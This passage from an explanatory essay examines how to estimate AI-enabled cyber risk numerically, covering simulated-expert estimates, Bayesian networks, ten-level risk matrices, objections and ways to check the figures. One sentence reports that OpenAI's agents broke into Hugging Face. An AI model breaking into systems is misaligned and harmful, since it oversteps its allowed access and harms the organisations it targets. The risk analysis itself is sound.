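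For the other eight scenarios, and for the AI figures in the table, the team used language models to make the estimates. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and asked for an estimate and an explanation from each. A human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences sometimes made the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the human experts did, perhaps because all five were the same model in different roles. The 200-fold range above is therefore probably narrower than the range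 the human experts would have given.

The simulated estimates sometimes implied, oddly, that a more capable AI posed less risk. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones, which lowered the average without any change in the attackers' abilities.

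Language models make it practical to estimate thousands of values, and they may become better forecasters. But their agreement with nine people doesn't show that either the models or the people are right. An AI company would also have a conflict of interest if it used its own model to estimate how dangerous that model was.

### Bayesian networks and a ten-level matrix

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds for cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. SaferAI uses one too, but Jackson and colleagues put more emphasis on updating it as tests, attack reports and other evidence arrive. Their example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

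Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can write messages that fool trained staff. They run a trial that such a model would pass 80% of the time and a weaker one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability rises to:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

The network then recalculates everything that depends on this, such as the number of successful frauds. A company could set a limit on that result and see how close each new piece of evidence moves the result to the limit. The update is only as reliable as the 80% and 10% figures, which somebody has to estimate.

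Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI in 2025. As Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. With chances of 10%, 1% and 1%, the result would be 1 in 100,000. Assessors can use event trees to find the scenarios, but they put likelihood and severity into broad bands and read the result from a risk matrix with ten levels instead of reporting a precise probability.

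The return to a matrix is notable because the approach borrows from nuclear engineering, which did learn to work with probabilities. Still, this matrix is much better than one built on "possible" and "major", because its likelihood bands have stated odds. Users can multiply likelihood by severity and check the result, as they could with the scales in FIPS 65. A band that covers a factor of ten may also be as precise as the evidence allows, if SaferAI's simulation can't place a loss within a factor of 100.

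Companies usually have to decide about a change in risk, which the matrix can hide. If a band ran from $100 million to $1 billion a year, the baseline of $102 million and both of the AI figures in the table would fall into it, so an almost sixfold increase in damage would leave the rating unchanged. As with other matrices, users also couldn't add up the levels across scenarios. Companies could avoid both problems by keeping the underlying estimates and using the matrix only to present them, but managers who see a level 6 may not ask for the estimates.

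### Objections and replies

**Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.** Nuclear engineers also had few meltdowns to study, so they estimated how likely the smaller failures that could lead to one were. AI researchers can partly copy this by testing how much a model helps with each step of an attack, but they can't test how many people want to carry out the attack. As with meltdowns, the absence of past catastrophes gives only a weak upper limit on the yearly rate, and that limit would apply to a world without today's AI.

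**Nobody can list all the scenarios.** *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter et al., 2025) argues that analysts haven't thought of many of the worst AI disasters, so they can't assign probabilities to them. People also tend to imagine disasters like those they have already seen. SaferAI accepted that its choice of scenarios favoured familiar attacks, and thought this reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months. Its nine scenarios dealt with misuse by people, so none had an AI as the attacker, but seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

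Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters separately estimate their likelihood and cost, much as insurers do with terrorism scenarios. This would make the list of scenarios longer but could not complete it. Two groups working independently could estimate how many scenarios were missing. If one listed 40, the other listed 50 and 20 were on both lists, a standard method for estimating animal populations would give a total of about 100, including 30 that neither group had found. The true number would probably be higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same things.

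Donn Parker objected to estimating computer crime because attackers adapt, and his objection applies strongly here. SaferAI's scenario covers ten gangs that get in through software flaws, which are the starting point of only 29% of ransomware attacks. If AI helped defenders repair those flaws, the gangs could switch to stolen passwords, and the scenario would show a fall in risk that hadn't happened. The ransomware group Cl0p has already shifted from stealing and scrambling data to increasingly just stealing it. SaferAI also left out most of the defenders' response because it assumed attackers would adopt AI faster.

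The best reply is to estimate the total risk from all routes into a company and to give every estimate an expiry date. Insurers manage with prices they revise each year. An AI company could revise its estimates before each major release, but an estimate valid for a few months isn't much help with a model whose weights anyone can download and keep.

Multiplying uncertain estimates compounds their uncertainty. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16. When the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and a factor of four is more typical. But they may not be independent. For example, higher success rates would probably attract more gangs, and SaferAI's calculation leaves out this link.

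Checking estimates against known totals can help control the errors. The scenario implies about $21 million a year in ransoms for the ten gangs, or roughly $600 million when scaled up to the whole industry. The actual worldwide total for 2024 was $813 million. But each gang in the scenario succeeds about 13 times a year, while the historical figures the team collected suggest 30 to 40. Using the historical rate would make the baseline almost three times as high, but it would also raise ransoms to about twice the actual total. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Readers can discover this only because the team published its numbers, which is an advantage over a report that calls the risk "moderate".

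The most serious objection may be that companies will choose convenient numbers, because the method makes this easy. A company could halve its estimate by lowering each of the nine success rates by about 7%, for example from 60% to 56%, and no single change would look unreasonable. Publishing every factor would help, but critics could show only that the numbers were debatable. It would be better for a regulator or another outside body to choose the experts and collect their estimates before the company knew which answer would let it release the model. Companies would be no less tempted to choose convenient ratings if the ratings were in words.

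### What could be checked within two years

Some of these estimates could meet evidence fairly soon.

| Estimate | Possible check |
|---|---|
| How much AI improves one step of an attack | Trials in which some testers use AI and others don't |
| Attempts per gang and how far they get | Records of security firms and large companies |
| Ransoms and recovery costs | Traced payments and insurance claims |
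| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Nothing in so short a time |

SaferAI hopes to register predictions before trials of the first kind begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Detecting small effects would require large trials. Researchers would need about 1,000 attempts with AI and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 66% in the probability of breaking in. They would need roughly 320 of each to have the same chance of detecting the larger effect on running the software, an increase from 50% to 61%.

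Records of real attacks would be a better guide to what criminals do. SaferAI predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks that both steal and encrypt data will become substantially more frequent per gang, and that security firms should be able to see the change. To see it, the firms would need to sort their records by type of attack. The table's middle column has 154 more successful attacks a year than the baseline, but ransomware groups claimed roughly 600 to 800 victims a month in early 2025. At that rate, an extra 154 a year would add only about 2% and be easy to miss.

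Even a clear increase in attacks would be hard to attribute to a particular AI model, because models, attackers and defences all change at once. Murray and colleagues suggest recording which open and closed models were available at each date. If attacks didn't increase when the estimates implied they would, the result would be easier to interpret, and the team says it would be a reason to review its assumptions.

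If the ransomware estimates proved accurate, that would justify more trust in the estimates for similar crimes. It would be much weaker evidence for the estimates about biological weapons or loss of control, because those would come from different experts, who would have had far less feedback on their earlier guesses.
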